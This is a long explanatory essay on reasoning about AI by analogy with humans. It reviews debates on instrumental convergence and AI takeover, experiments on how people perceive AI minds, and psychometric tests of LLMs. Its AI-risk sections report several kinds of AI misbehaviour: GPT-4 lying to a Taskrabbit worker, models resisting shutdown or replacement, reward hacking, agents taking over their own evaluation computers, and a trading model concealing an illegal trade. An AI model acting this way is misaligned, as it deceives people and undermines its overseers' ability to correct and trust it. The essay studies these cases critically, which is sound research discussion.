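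Boudry thinks developers can and should keep AI goals limited in the same way. They could design an AI to pursue a task only while it was running and always subject to new instructions, and cut its reward to zero if it resisted shutdown at all. He would expect a robust drive for self-preservation if AI systems copied themselves and competed without human supervision. He thinks current development is more like the breeding of domestic animals, in which people decide which ones reproduce.

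Boudry also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who suspects that people who fear AI takeover are extrapolating from their own taste for dominance. Pinker jokes that women are already an example of highly intelligent beings without this defect, though Boudry points out that women still want to stay alive. Pinker's objection to projecting a love of power onto machines is fair, but it doesn't affect the argument from means and ends, which doesn't assume that machines would love power.

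Boudry mainly objects to the assumption that an AI will have a lasting goal. He gives little reason to doubt that an AI with such a goal would have some incentive to avoid shutdown. He offered a reader the example of an intelligent drone that is ordered to find its target and blow itself up, and has no survival instinct. The reader replied that the drone still has to avoid blowing up before it gets there. The drone would then be surviving as a means to its goal, although Boudry would say that it is just executing a strategy and doesn't care about anything.

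AI systems may also acquire lasting goals without evolving, because developers want AI that can do long jobs. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports the AI researcher Paul Christiano's figures for a benchmark of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. By November 2026, AI systems completed about 40 percent of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2 percent a year earlier. A system doing ten hours' work has to keep pursuing its goal despite obstacles. It wouldn't have to keep that goal after the job was over, so Boudry could still be right that such goals can be limited in time.

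Limiting them reliably may be harder than he suggests. Another reader pointed out that the goals an AI learns may not match the reward its developers specified. The zero-reward rule also works only if somebody notices the resistance. In the example above, a machine that resists unnoticed has a 0.9 chance of earning its reward, compared with 0.63 if it complies. If it pursues the reward, the rule will deter it only when the chance of detection is above 30 percent. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, makes a similar point about training with an imperfect monitor. When breaking a safety rule brings more reward on average than keeping it, even after penalties, training can favour treating the rule as an obstacle.

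Boudry accepts that an AI able to take over the world would need long-term plans and stable aims, and could fairly be said to have real goals. He denies only that such goals appear automatically once an AI is intelligent enough. Bostrom could agree with much of this, since he also denies that intelligence determines what an agent wants. They disagree more about how easily an AI could end up with a lasting goal that its makers can't override.

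### Mitchell's cup of coffee

The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up the argument from means and ends by saying that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, used the same example to argue against it. She said that people asked to get a cup of coffee don't start gathering all the world's resources and making sure that nobody can stop them. She concludes that the argument rests on a mistaken assumption about how intelligence works.

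Someone fetching coffee takes some care to survive, such as looking before crossing the road, but doesn't go to extremes. This is a good counterexample to the idea that every intelligent agent pursues every task without limit. People don't do more because the danger is small and they have other things to do. If the chance of being stopped is one in a thousand, preventing it can add at most 0.001 to the chance of success, which isn't worth much effort. People also get tired, care about their neighbours and know that the coffee isn't very important.

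An AI would behave like Mitchell's coffee fetcher if something in it served the same function as those other concerns. An AI that cared only about the coffee might keep pursuing tiny improvements, because it would have no other concern to weigh against them. Expecting restraint from an AI just because people show it would be the same mistake that Yudkowsky described, but with a reassuring conclusion. An AI might well learn restraint from people's writing or from training, but we would need evidence that it had.

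Mitchell also mentions the science fiction writer Ted Chiang's suggestion that people who imagine an AI pursuing one goal regardless of the consequences are thinking of a large corporation. If so, they are still reasoning by analogy, but with a corporation rather than a person. A corporation can resist being closed down without fearing death, although the people who run it have human motives.

### The worker GPT-4 hired

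People on both sides cite tests in which LLMs have lied or avoided shutdown, and they often draw opposite conclusions from the same test. In 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told one such story on American television. He said OpenAI's GPT-4 couldn't solve a captcha, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it asked a worker on Taskrabbit, a site for hiring people, to solve it. When the worker wondered if he was dealing with a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. Harari took this as proof that AI can already manipulate people.

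Quanta Magazine compared the story with transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that ran the test. The testers had told GPT-4 to hire a human to open an account with a captcha-solving service. They said it already had a Taskrabbit account, gave it a credit card and had it use the name Mary Brown. They dealt with the worker on its behalf, and when it lost track of the job, they reminded it that it couldn't solve captchas but the worker could. Harari's version closely follows the one OpenAI published, which leaves out the prompts and the help.

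GPT-4 seems to have made up the vision impairment by itself. According to the magazine, this is because an LLM produces likely text, and bad eyesight is a likely reason for a woman called Mary Brown to need help with a captcha. This may explain where the lie came from, but the worker was still deceived. The test is therefore some evidence that an LLM will lie to complete a task people have given it, but not that GPT-4 came up with the plan to hire someone or wanted anything beyond the task.

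The magazine makes a similar criticism of Hinton's story. It points to a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that checks AI systems for deception. The instructions gave a chatbot the goal of promoting renewable energy and told it that nothing else mattered. The chatbot then read that the company was about to replace it because the company no longer shared this goal. (Hinton says he was relying on a different document, about Anthropic's Claude 4.)

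The Apollo test is very weak evidence of a fear of death. It is more relevant to instrumental convergence, because the instructions gave the model the lasting goal that the argument assumes, and avoiding replacement was a means to that goal. But a model might have done the same if it was merely following an extreme instruction or playing the part that the scenario seemed to call for.

### What chimpanzees have to do with it

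Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare such tests with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They take seriously the possibility of AI scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that developers don't want, but they criticize the quality of the evidence.

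The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs from Allen and Beatrix Gardner, the researchers who raised her. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which seemed to show that she could combine words to describe something new. But researchers in this field tended to write down impressive moments without working out how often they would happen by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace began as an enthusiast, but when he carefully recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim, with his trainers, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs of repeated demands for an orange, with no grammar.

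Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on scheming. Striking anecdotes, like the one about the Taskrabbit worker, spread without their context, and many studies have no proper comparison. In some studies, researchers tell the model both to achieve a goal no matter what and to shut down, then describe its wavering as resistance to shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless story, where nobody would interpret the same amount of wavering as a threat to humanity. For example, a model might have instructions to recommend one dessert and information that another is better.

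They also object to saying that a model "pretends" or "understands that it is scheming" when a simpler description would fit. An actor can play a gangster convincingly, even in unrehearsed scenes, but we can't infer from this how he treats his friends. Still, an AI that is only playing a part can have real effects if it has real tools, and Mitchell and Boudry both warn against giving one access to a bank account.

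Some researchers who run these tests limit their own claims. One team found that a model managing shares made an illegal trade and lied about it to its manager. The team called this an "existence proof" and declined to say how likely it was in practice. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of relying on anecdotes, since a single case is enough to show that something can happen, but it doesn't establish a lasting tendency. Summerfield and colleagues also accept that their comparison is imperfect in one respect, because AI abilities are growing fast and the apes' were not.

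Palisade Research has since collected much more data, running more than 100,000 trials on 13 LLMs for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2025). Some models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Under some conditions, a model did so in up to 97 percent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. How often this happened varied a lot between models and depended on the wording and placement of the instructions.

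Boudry had written that current LLMs are completely indifferent to being shut down, so a reader raised these results with him in the discussion at Human Progress. Boudry replied that a real drive to stay alive wouldn't depend on the wording, so this looked more like role-play. The reader answered that a model doesn't need a stable drive to be less than completely indifferent. Both seem to be right. The results are poor evidence for anything like a fear of death, which should show up however people phrase the request. But someone who needs to switch a system off will care about what it does under the instructions it actually has, and a rate of 97 percent is too high to dismiss as a rare accident.

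### Christiano's argument from reward

Paul Christiano warned of AI takeover in November 2026 with an argument that doesn't depend on human motives. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the method of training LLMs with human feedback, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a lecture in Toronto, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people would be unable to stop them. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises his reasoning.

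Like the game-playing systems that went in circles collecting points, a model in training can sometimes score better by cheating than by doing what its developers intended. Developers can penalise the cheating they detect, but some models then learn to cheat more cleverly. On this account, training produces models that want high scores, which is not the same as wanting to help. According to Fakti's *Paul Christiano* (2026), such a system comes to see the rules and the people who impose them as obstacles, even if it doesn't hate anyone.

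Christiano's main example is an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and took over the computers running their own evaluation. According to Wiblin, Christiano thinks this followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

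Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, connects this to instrumental convergence. If a task is hard enough, the best way to get a high score may be to control the grading, and then to control whoever might correct the grade. Wiblin notes that models usually have limited computing power for each task, so getting extra makes them more likely to finish and win approval.

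This answers part of Boudry's objection, because it explains how an AI could get a goal that nobody intended without evolving as animals did. There is good evidence that models cheat for reward, but it is still a forecast that they will go from cheating on tests to opposing people in general. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* also attributes much of current models' bad behaviour to training incentives, especially on tasks that are hard to check. It describes the behaviour as coming more from something like unconscious habits than from a coherent aim, but still considers the problem potentially catastrophic if nobody solves it.

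Christiano says he has no quantitative model and that any probability is a subjective opinion. If companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance of takeover at about 50 percent. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published a week after the lecture, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. In September, according to Infobae, he had estimated 4 percent for one year and 15 percent for three. One thing that changed in between was his view of how quickly AI is improving, which bears mainly on whether an AI could take over and much less on whether it would want to.

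What such a system would want also depends on which goal training produces. Mowshowitz points out that an AI might get its reward and then lose interest in controlling anything. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a self-described speculative piece, distinguishes an AI that wants a high reward on its current task from one that wants developers to deploy it, whatever its reward. The first has no reason to care what happens after the task ends. The second would try to avoid being replaced, which could look much like a fear of death.

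## How beliefs about an AI's mind change trust, fear and moral concern

People react to what they think an AI is like, whether or not they are right. Someone who believes that a chatbot dreads being switched off may pity it or worry about what it will do to stay on. Pity seems to require thinking that the chatbot can feel, while worry seems to require thinking that it can act on its own.

News stories and science fiction often portray an AI as both autonomous (able to govern itself) and sentient (able to sense and feel), so Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. Autonomy and sentience roughly resemble the dimensions of agency and experience.

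### The four versions of Corion

The researchers began with three pilot studies of 374 US adults. One asked people what autonomy and sentience meant to them. They associated autonomy with independence, freedom and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking and awareness. In another, people ranked the capacities that belong to each idea and put free will under both, so the two ideas overlapped before the main experiments. The last pilot tested the descriptions the researchers planned to use.

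The four main experiments were preregistered and included 2,702 US adults. Everyone read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and looks things up. In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when a cool breeze entered the room and stopped its calculations to read about wind and heat. The version without autonomy stayed off until someone switched it on. In the sentient version, Corion took intense pleasure in the breeze and was content for a long time afterwards, while the version without sentience felt nothing.

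Participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. They rated Corion's autonomy, sentience and mind from 0 to 100. They also answered questions about AI in general, such as whether AIs deserve respect, whether fairness applies to them, whether they may harm people, and whether governments should ban some advanced kinds.

Experiment 1 (254 people) varied only autonomy, and Experiment 2 (256 people) varied only sentience. The effect size d is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically reliable.

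| Effect size (d) | Autonomy (Experiment 1) | Sentience (Experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Corion has a mind | 1.47 | 2.14 |
| Corion has the capacity not described | 1.30 | 1.64 |
| AIs deserve good treatment | 0.44 | 0.24* |
| Fairness applies to AIs | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| AIs may be harmful | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Support for bans | 0.12* | 0.30 |

Both descriptions changed people's views of Corion far more than their views of AI in general. That is sensible, since one imaginary assistant is little evidence about other AIs.

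Experiments 3 and 4 don't establish Pauketat and colleagues' conclusion that sentience increases moral concern more than autonomy does, because the difference was small and not very consistent. Each person read about an AI called Corion that had sentience, autonomy, both or neither. In Experiment 3 (741 people), sentience accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in answers about good treatment and autonomy for 1 percent, in each case leaving aside the effect of the other capacity. In Experiment 4 (1,451 people), each accounted for about 2 percent. People in Experiment 4 showed the least moral concern for AIs when Corion had neither capacity, but they didn't show clearly more concern when it had both than when it had only one.

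Autonomy increased perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it, but the effect was always small. In Experiment 4, it accounted for only 0.3 percent of the variation. Sentience increased perceived harm in Experiment 2 but not in the two later experiments. It also raised support for bans in Experiment 2, but lowered it in Experiment 3 and had no effect in Experiment 4. Autonomy never changed support for bans. Reading about a sentient or autonomous machine may therefore make people slightly more uneasy without consistently changing whether they support a ban.

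Across all 42 effect sizes from the four experiments, sentience had an average effect of d = 0.90 and autonomy 0.70. These averages combine very large effects, such as that of calling Corion sentient on how sentient it seemed (2.91), with much smaller effects on attitudes. The effect on moral concern is therefore likely to be well below 0.90. Sentience still had the larger average effect when the researchers excluded ratings of perceived autonomy and sentience.

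### From feeling to self-direction

People who read only that Corion was sentient rated its autonomy about 37 points higher than people who read that it was not. Reading only that it was autonomous raised its perceived sentience by about 30 points. In Experiments 3 and 4, the text explicitly stated whether Corion could act independently, but people still thought the sentient version was slightly more autonomous. This effect was again larger than the effect of autonomy on perceived sentience.

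A being that can enjoy a breeze can't necessarily choose its own goals. A newborn baby, for example, feels hunger and pain long before it can direct its own life. People may assume that feeling and choosing goals go together because most of the feeling creatures they know also move around, seek what they like and avoid what hurts. Making the same assumption about an AI without further evidence is projection.

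Evidence that an AI has feelings would be some evidence that it has preferences, since an AI that really suffered when it did a certain task would presumably prefer not to do it. But having a preference is different from being able to set one's own goals or override instructions. A user who decides that a companion chatbot gets lonely may also start to expect it to make plans, and read an odd reply as an attempt to keep her talking.

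The argument from means and ends doesn't depend on feelings, so the leap could also mislead people who see no feelings in a machine. If they think self-direction comes from feeling, they may conclude that the machine won't pursue anything on its own.

Pauketat and colleagues suspect that sentience seemed threatening in Experiment 2 because participants could assume that a sentient Corion was also autonomous. They were told nothing about its autonomy. In the later experiments, the text specified Corion's autonomy, and sentience no longer seemed threatening. An exploratory analysis of Experiment 4 supports this explanation. But Experiment 3 also took place after ChatGPT's release, and the news coverage may have changed what people found frightening.

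### Which beliefs go with taking advice

In most of Myers and Everett's studies, people said they would trust a more intelligent AI more, but people can say this without having to act on it. In 2024, Colombatto and colleagues surveyed 410 people about ChatGPT's mind and also had them decide whether to follow its advice.

Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw an answer presented as ChatGPT's and could change their own. This advice came from earlier participants so that the researchers could control it, and it was right 62 percent of the time, about as often as the people receiving it. When the advice disagreed with them, people switched 58 percent of the time, but their accuracy hardly changed.

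People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT followed its advice more often, while those who attributed more experience to it, such as happiness or fear, followed it slightly less often. Ratings of its consciousness had a very weak negative correlation with taking its advice (−0.10), and the data supported no correlation about 50 times more strongly than a positive one. Yet people who thought ChatGPT more conscious also said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25). Measuring only stated trust would therefore have given the false impression that seeing ChatGPT as conscious made people rely on it more in this task.

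Colombatto and colleagues suggest that an emotional AI may seem volatile or biased, which is a drawback in a source of facts. Feelings might count in its favour when the question is about a relationship or someone's mental health. *Influencing human-AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* reports that people who thought the mental health chatbot had caring motives also found it more trustworthy and better at its job, though this result is again based on what people said.

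The advice study can't establish that beliefs about ChatGPT's mind affected how much of its advice people took, because the researchers didn't change those beliefs. Someone who already relied on chatbots may have rated ChatGPT as intelligent for that reason. People who often used companion apps attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and took less of its advice, but they may differ from other people in many ways.

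### Doing wrong and being wronged

Philosophers and psychologists distinguish moral agency, the ability to do right or wrong, from moral patiency, the ability to be treated rightly or wrongly. A toddler who breaks a vase has hardly done anything wrong, but hurting the toddler would be very wrong. A company that pollutes a river may deserve blame, though few people worry about hurting the company. Someone can likewise blame a chatbot for bad advice without thinking that insulting it would be cruel.

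*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) compared these judgements across 14 AIs and 12 other things, including a rock, an ant, a corporation and an adult human. Each of the 975 US participants saw a picture and a two-sentence description of each of 13 of these. To measure moral agency, participants were asked how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. For moral patiency, they were asked how wrong it would be to harm the thing and how much moral concern it deserves.

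| Average rating (0 to 100) | Lowest AI | Highest AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, a robot puppy: 22 | Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy: 39 |
| Experience | Roomba, a vacuum cleaner: 5 | Jennie: 17 |
| Moral agency | Roomba: 23 | Tesla's Full Self-Driving car: 55 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba: 18 | Jennie: 36 |

People rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock, but about as morally responsible as a cat. They rated the Tesla about as morally responsible as a chimpanzee. All the AIs scored far below an adult human in moral agency and below an ant in moral patiency.

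Perceived mind explains only part of the moral patiency and moral agency that people attribute to AIs. Among the AIs, ten extra points of experience went with about four extra points of moral patiency, and ten extra points of agency went with about two. Ten extra points of either experience or agency went with about three extra points of moral agency. Together, agency and experience accounted for only 18 percent of the variation in moral patiency and 11 percent in moral agency.

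People rated Cicero, a program that plays a board game, highest in agency of any AI, and its description mentioned deceptive strategies. Yet only Roomba and AlphaZero, another game-playing program, scored lower in moral agency. Ladak and colleagues suggest that the possible harm affects the rating. Cheating at a board game does little damage, whereas a car can kill someone. Perceived mind doesn't fully explain moral patiency either, since people thought a river had almost no mind but deserved a lot of moral concern. The four AIs with the highest moral patiency all had physical bodies.

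The questions can't fully separate participants' views of an AI from their views of the people behind it. A participant who said it would be wrong for a Tesla to harm someone may have been thinking of Tesla the company, and one who objected to damaging the car may have been thinking of its owner. The researchers ran an extra analysis and think this is unlikely to explain their results. They worry that people who hold a machine responsible may excuse its makers. But people don't seem to put all the blame on machines. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) notes earlier findings that people often blame AIs less than humans for similar wrongdoing.

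Users' views of real chatbots also suggest that judgements of sentience and moral agency can vary separately. *Digital Companionship* (2025) compared people who use ChatGPT with people who use Replika, a companion chatbot. One group saw far more sentience in its chatbot than the other (average ratings of 5.43 and 2.14) and was also more in favour of treating AIs well. The groups barely differed in how much moral agency they saw.

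Moral concern for an AI could also conflict with efforts to make it safe for humans. Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, warns that people who wrongly think an AI is sentient might oppose aligning its values with ours, because that would look like brainwashing. The opposite mistake could lead people to allow suffering on an enormous scale.

### What short descriptions can't settle

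In the Corion experiment, the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, so the differences in people's answers very probably came from the descriptions. It is less clear that people would react the same way to an AI they actually used.

Corion doesn't exist, and some versions of it are hard to imagine. For example, films have plenty of machines that feel and act freely, but hardly any that feel and can't act. Pauketat and colleagues admit this, but argue that people's existing opinions about sentient AI are worth studying even if no such AI exists.

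The answers are also only stated attitudes. It is easy to agree that AIs deserve respect when that doesn't mean paying more for a service or giving one up. Caviola points out that believing in AI sentience might change whom people befriend without affecting how they vote. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) argues that people who use the same words to call a chatbot conscious can be expressing quite different mental states, a difference nobody has yet studied systematically.

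Relationships with chatbots can last for months, and a study of a single session can overstate a chatbot's lasting appeal and miss people's growing attachment to it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports a month-long experiment in which about 2,000 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers made some versions warmer and others colder. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people's sadness when conversations ended grew over the month, and it grew faster with the warmer versions.

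Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, followed 110 users of AI companions who tried a new, generic chatbot. By the third week, their views of the chatbot were much closer to their views of their own companions. First impressions of an AI's mind may therefore be a poor guide to how regular users come to see it.

### Whether people come to see themselves as language models

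People can also draw analogies from machines to humans. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) uses the title term for the biased belief that human thought works like an LLM. Someone might suspect this because LLMs can talk like people.

Capraro proposes two ways the belief could spread. One is analogy, where people notice that humans and LLMs produce similar language and infer that humans share other features of LLMs. The other is vocabulary. People have long described the mind in terms of the technology of their time, such as hydraulics and later computers, and they may now say that a friend who misremembers something is "hallucinating".

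Similar wording is weak evidence that people think like LLMs, just as a chatbot's apology is weak evidence of remorse, because similar words can come from different processes. Capraro accepts that people also predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned, and objects only to treating these partial similarities as a complete account of human thought. But calling the belief that people think like LLMs biased assumes that this account is wrong, and the weakness of the argument doesn't show that.

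Capraro hypothesizes that if the belief spread, workers would seem easier to replace, fluent answers would be mistaken for understanding, and people would seem less responsible for what they do. When Capraro proposed the idea in 2026, there was no scale for measuring the belief and no direct evidence of how common it was or what effects it had. It is also unclear who would be most likely to hold it, though using LLMs a lot might encourage it and knowing how they work might weaken it.

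The closest measurements are of how people rate human minds. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024), participants rated their own agency and experience higher after seeing an LLM's answers than before, but rated these capacities as less uniquely human. The drop in uniqueness fits Capraro's idea because it narrows the gap between people and machines, but the higher self-ratings don't fit the worry that people will see less mind in themselves.

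People may also respond to LLMs by looking for new ways to set humans apart. Pauketat and colleagues call this the "AI effect". Stanford researchers writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology say that AI may already be changing what people think it means to be human. Someone who used to think logic and language made us human might now choose something that LLMs seem to lack. To test Capraro's proposal, researchers would have to show some people an LLM's work and then ask whether they think their own minds produce sentences in the same way.

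## Tests of whether human psychology predicts AI behaviour

If we learn that someone is agreeable, we can make modest predictions about how they will treat a stranger. Someone who reasons about AI by analogy with people hopes that such links also hold for machines. Researchers have checked many of them by giving LLMs the questionnaires, experiments and puzzles that psychologists use on people. An LLM may answer one question as a person would but then act differently from a person who gave that answer, so the most useful tests check whether one of an LLM's traits or responses predicts another.

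### Whether a personality score predicts behaviour

The most widely used personality questionnaires measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions). *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) notes that, in people, the scores help predict divorce, success at work and mortality. They are much worse at predicting what someone will do in a single situation. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that correlations between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceed 0.20, which means the trait usually accounts for no more than about 4 percent of the differences between people in that behaviour.

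Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave LLMs questionnaires about the Big Five and self-control, and then gave 12 of them tasks adapted from psychology. One task measured risk-taking with a card game in which each extra card could bring a gain or a loss. To measure sycophancy, they asked an LLM about a moral dilemma, asked again with a user's opposing opinion attached, and checked whether its answer changed. Other tasks measured stereotyped associations and whether the LLM's confidence matched its accuracy.

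Training text predictors to be assistants made the LLMs describe themselves more consistently, and as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. But these self-descriptions predicted their behaviour poorly. Only about 24 percent of the links between a self-described trait and behaviour on a task were statistically reliable, and 52 percent of those were in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, but only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance.

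This comparison is a little unfair to the LLMs. Human studies look for correlations across different people, whereas Han and colleagues compared each model with itself under slightly different instructions and randomness settings. If one person took a personality test 27 times, small changes in her score probably wouldn't tell us much about her behaviour either.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing different models with one another. Contreras also wrote 300 new questionnaire items about things LLMs do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The items gave consistent scores on five traits, including verbosity and guardedness. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' answers to ordinary requests.

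The models' descriptions of themselves correlated only 0.09 on average with these ratings. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded. Self-descriptions matched the ratings best on verbosity, with a correlation of 0.40, although even that is uncertain with only 25 models. The models did differ in ways that observers could see, since the human ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with ratings by other LLMs.

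Self-descriptions also fail to predict the advice LLMs give. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned questionnaire statements into 2,262 everyday dilemmas and tested 25 LLMs. All of them rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but in dilemmas that divided people, most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. The researchers had reworded the questionnaire statements to be about giving advice, so the mismatch can't be explained by a difference between how someone behaves and what they advise others to do.

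### Asking about a specific intention

Psychologists can predict people's behaviour better by asking about a specific intention, such as "I intend to turn over cards carefully in this game", than about a general trait, such as "I am a cautious person". Such intentions correlate at about 0.47 with what people then do.

Kocielnik and colleagues asked 11 LLMs this kind of question. In some trials the task followed in the same conversation, and in others it came in a new conversation with no record of the LLM's answers.

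| Correlation between self-report and behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Within a single conversation, the average for the first three tasks was 0.40, close to the human figure. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing on the same tasks. The negative numbers for stereotypes mean an LLM gave more stereotyped answers when it had expressed a stronger intention to avoid them. Something similar can happen when people try hard to suppress a bias.

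Within a single conversation, an LLM can reread what it said about itself and act consistently with it. People can act on yesterday's intentions without a transcript, although they often don't. Across separate conversations, the LLMs described their sycophancy fairly consistently, but how sycophantic they were in one conversation did not predict how sycophantic they were in the other. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link overall between what they said about themselves and how they behaved. A test of whether an LLM's statements predict its later conduct therefore needs to measure that conduct in a separate conversation.

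### Giving an LLM a personality

Giving an LLM a persona changes its self-descriptions more reliably than its behaviour. When Han and colleagues gave LLMs an agreeable persona, self-described agreeableness rose sharply but sycophancy hardly changed. Kocielnik and colleagues found that personas made self-descriptions more stable across conversations but no better at predicting behaviour.

However, *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2026) found a human pattern that did carry over to language models. The study used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Agreeable people tend to cooperate more in such games, which also makes them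 easier to exploit.

Researchers told GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 that their agreeableness was either 1 or 5 on a five-point scale and kept the other traits fixed. High agreeableness increased cooperation in all three models, while the other traits had little effect. The later models cooperated more selectively and were harder to exploit than the older ones.

This result may differ from the one on sycophancy because "agreeable" is close in meaning to "cooperative", so telling an LLM that it is very agreeable is almost an instruction to cooperate. The description was also still in the LLM's context while it played. The experiment therefore shows that an LLM can act on a personality it has just been given, which is easier than having a lasting one.

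### Reading personality from a chatbot's writing

People usually judge a chatbot's personality from how it writes. Sophie Körner and colleagues at the University of Mainz tested these judgements in a study published in *Scientific Reports* in November 2026. Seventy people and seven chatbots filled in personality questionnaires and wrote about themselves in German. Ten human judges and six LLMs then read the texts, rated the writers' traits and guessed which writers were human.

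Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026) reports that the chatbots described themselves as more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic than the people did. One chatbot was very consistent when it answered the same questions again a day later. Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل يمتلك الذكاء الاصطناعي شخصية؟* gives a correlation of 0.88 between its Big Five scores on the two days. Human and LLM judges estimated every trait except narcissism better than chance. On average, their ratings correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.28 for the humans and 0.33 for the LLMs. The human judges were better at telling who had written a text, and were right 83 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the LLMs.

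These judgements are accurate in a limited sense, because the questionnaires and the texts are both self-descriptions and the study shows that one can help predict the other. A user who thinks a chatbot sounds conscientious may predict its questionnaire answers quite well but still have no idea how carefully it will check her accounts.

LLMs have also picked up people's habit of trying to look good when they think they're being evaluated, which makes questionnaires less reliable. PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards* reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 and other LLMs do this even more than people, and that the bias is stronger in larger and more recent models. *Your LLM, Your Style* recommends dropping questionnaires and measuring an LLM's tendencies from its choices in many concrete situations, which seems sensible given the results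 so far.

### Repeating classic experiments with LLMs

Researchers have also used LLMs as stand-ins for the participants in published experiments. If a charity found that people gave more when its leaflet showed a photograph of a child, psychologists would call that a main effect. If the photograph worked only on parents, they would call it an interaction, because the photograph's effect would depend on whether the reader had children.

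LLMs reproduce main effects fairly well but interactions less well. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites large replication projects in which GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 percent of main effects and 46 to 63 percent of interactions. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76 percent) but only 6 of 22 interactions (27 percent). Interactions are also harder to reproduce with new human participants, which explains some of this gap.

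LLMs predict the size of an effect less reliably than its direction. They often produce larger effects than people do, and sometimes find one where the original study found none. An LLM might correctly predict that a photograph would raise donations but greatly overestimate the increase. Larger models tend to do better. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 LLMs on nine experiments about business decisions. Qwen 2.5 72B reproduced seven of them, while the smaller 7B version failed on six.

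An LLM may also reproduce a published result because its training data described it, so new questions are a better test. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) describes earlier work in which simulated respondents closely matched people on survey questions whose answers could be inferred from past surveys, but not on a new question about support for the war in Ukraine. In the study's own experiments, LLMs and people clicked on significantly different places in real web pages, apps and graphs.

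An LLM that gets the average human answer right can still understate how much people's answers vary. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked ten people what someone should do in each of their dilemmas, and asked each LLM 20 times. When people were evenly split, a typical LLM gave the same recommendation more than 91 percent of the time. Ten models from different families also agreed with one another at least 83 percent of the time, so asking several chatbots is a poor substitute for asking several people.

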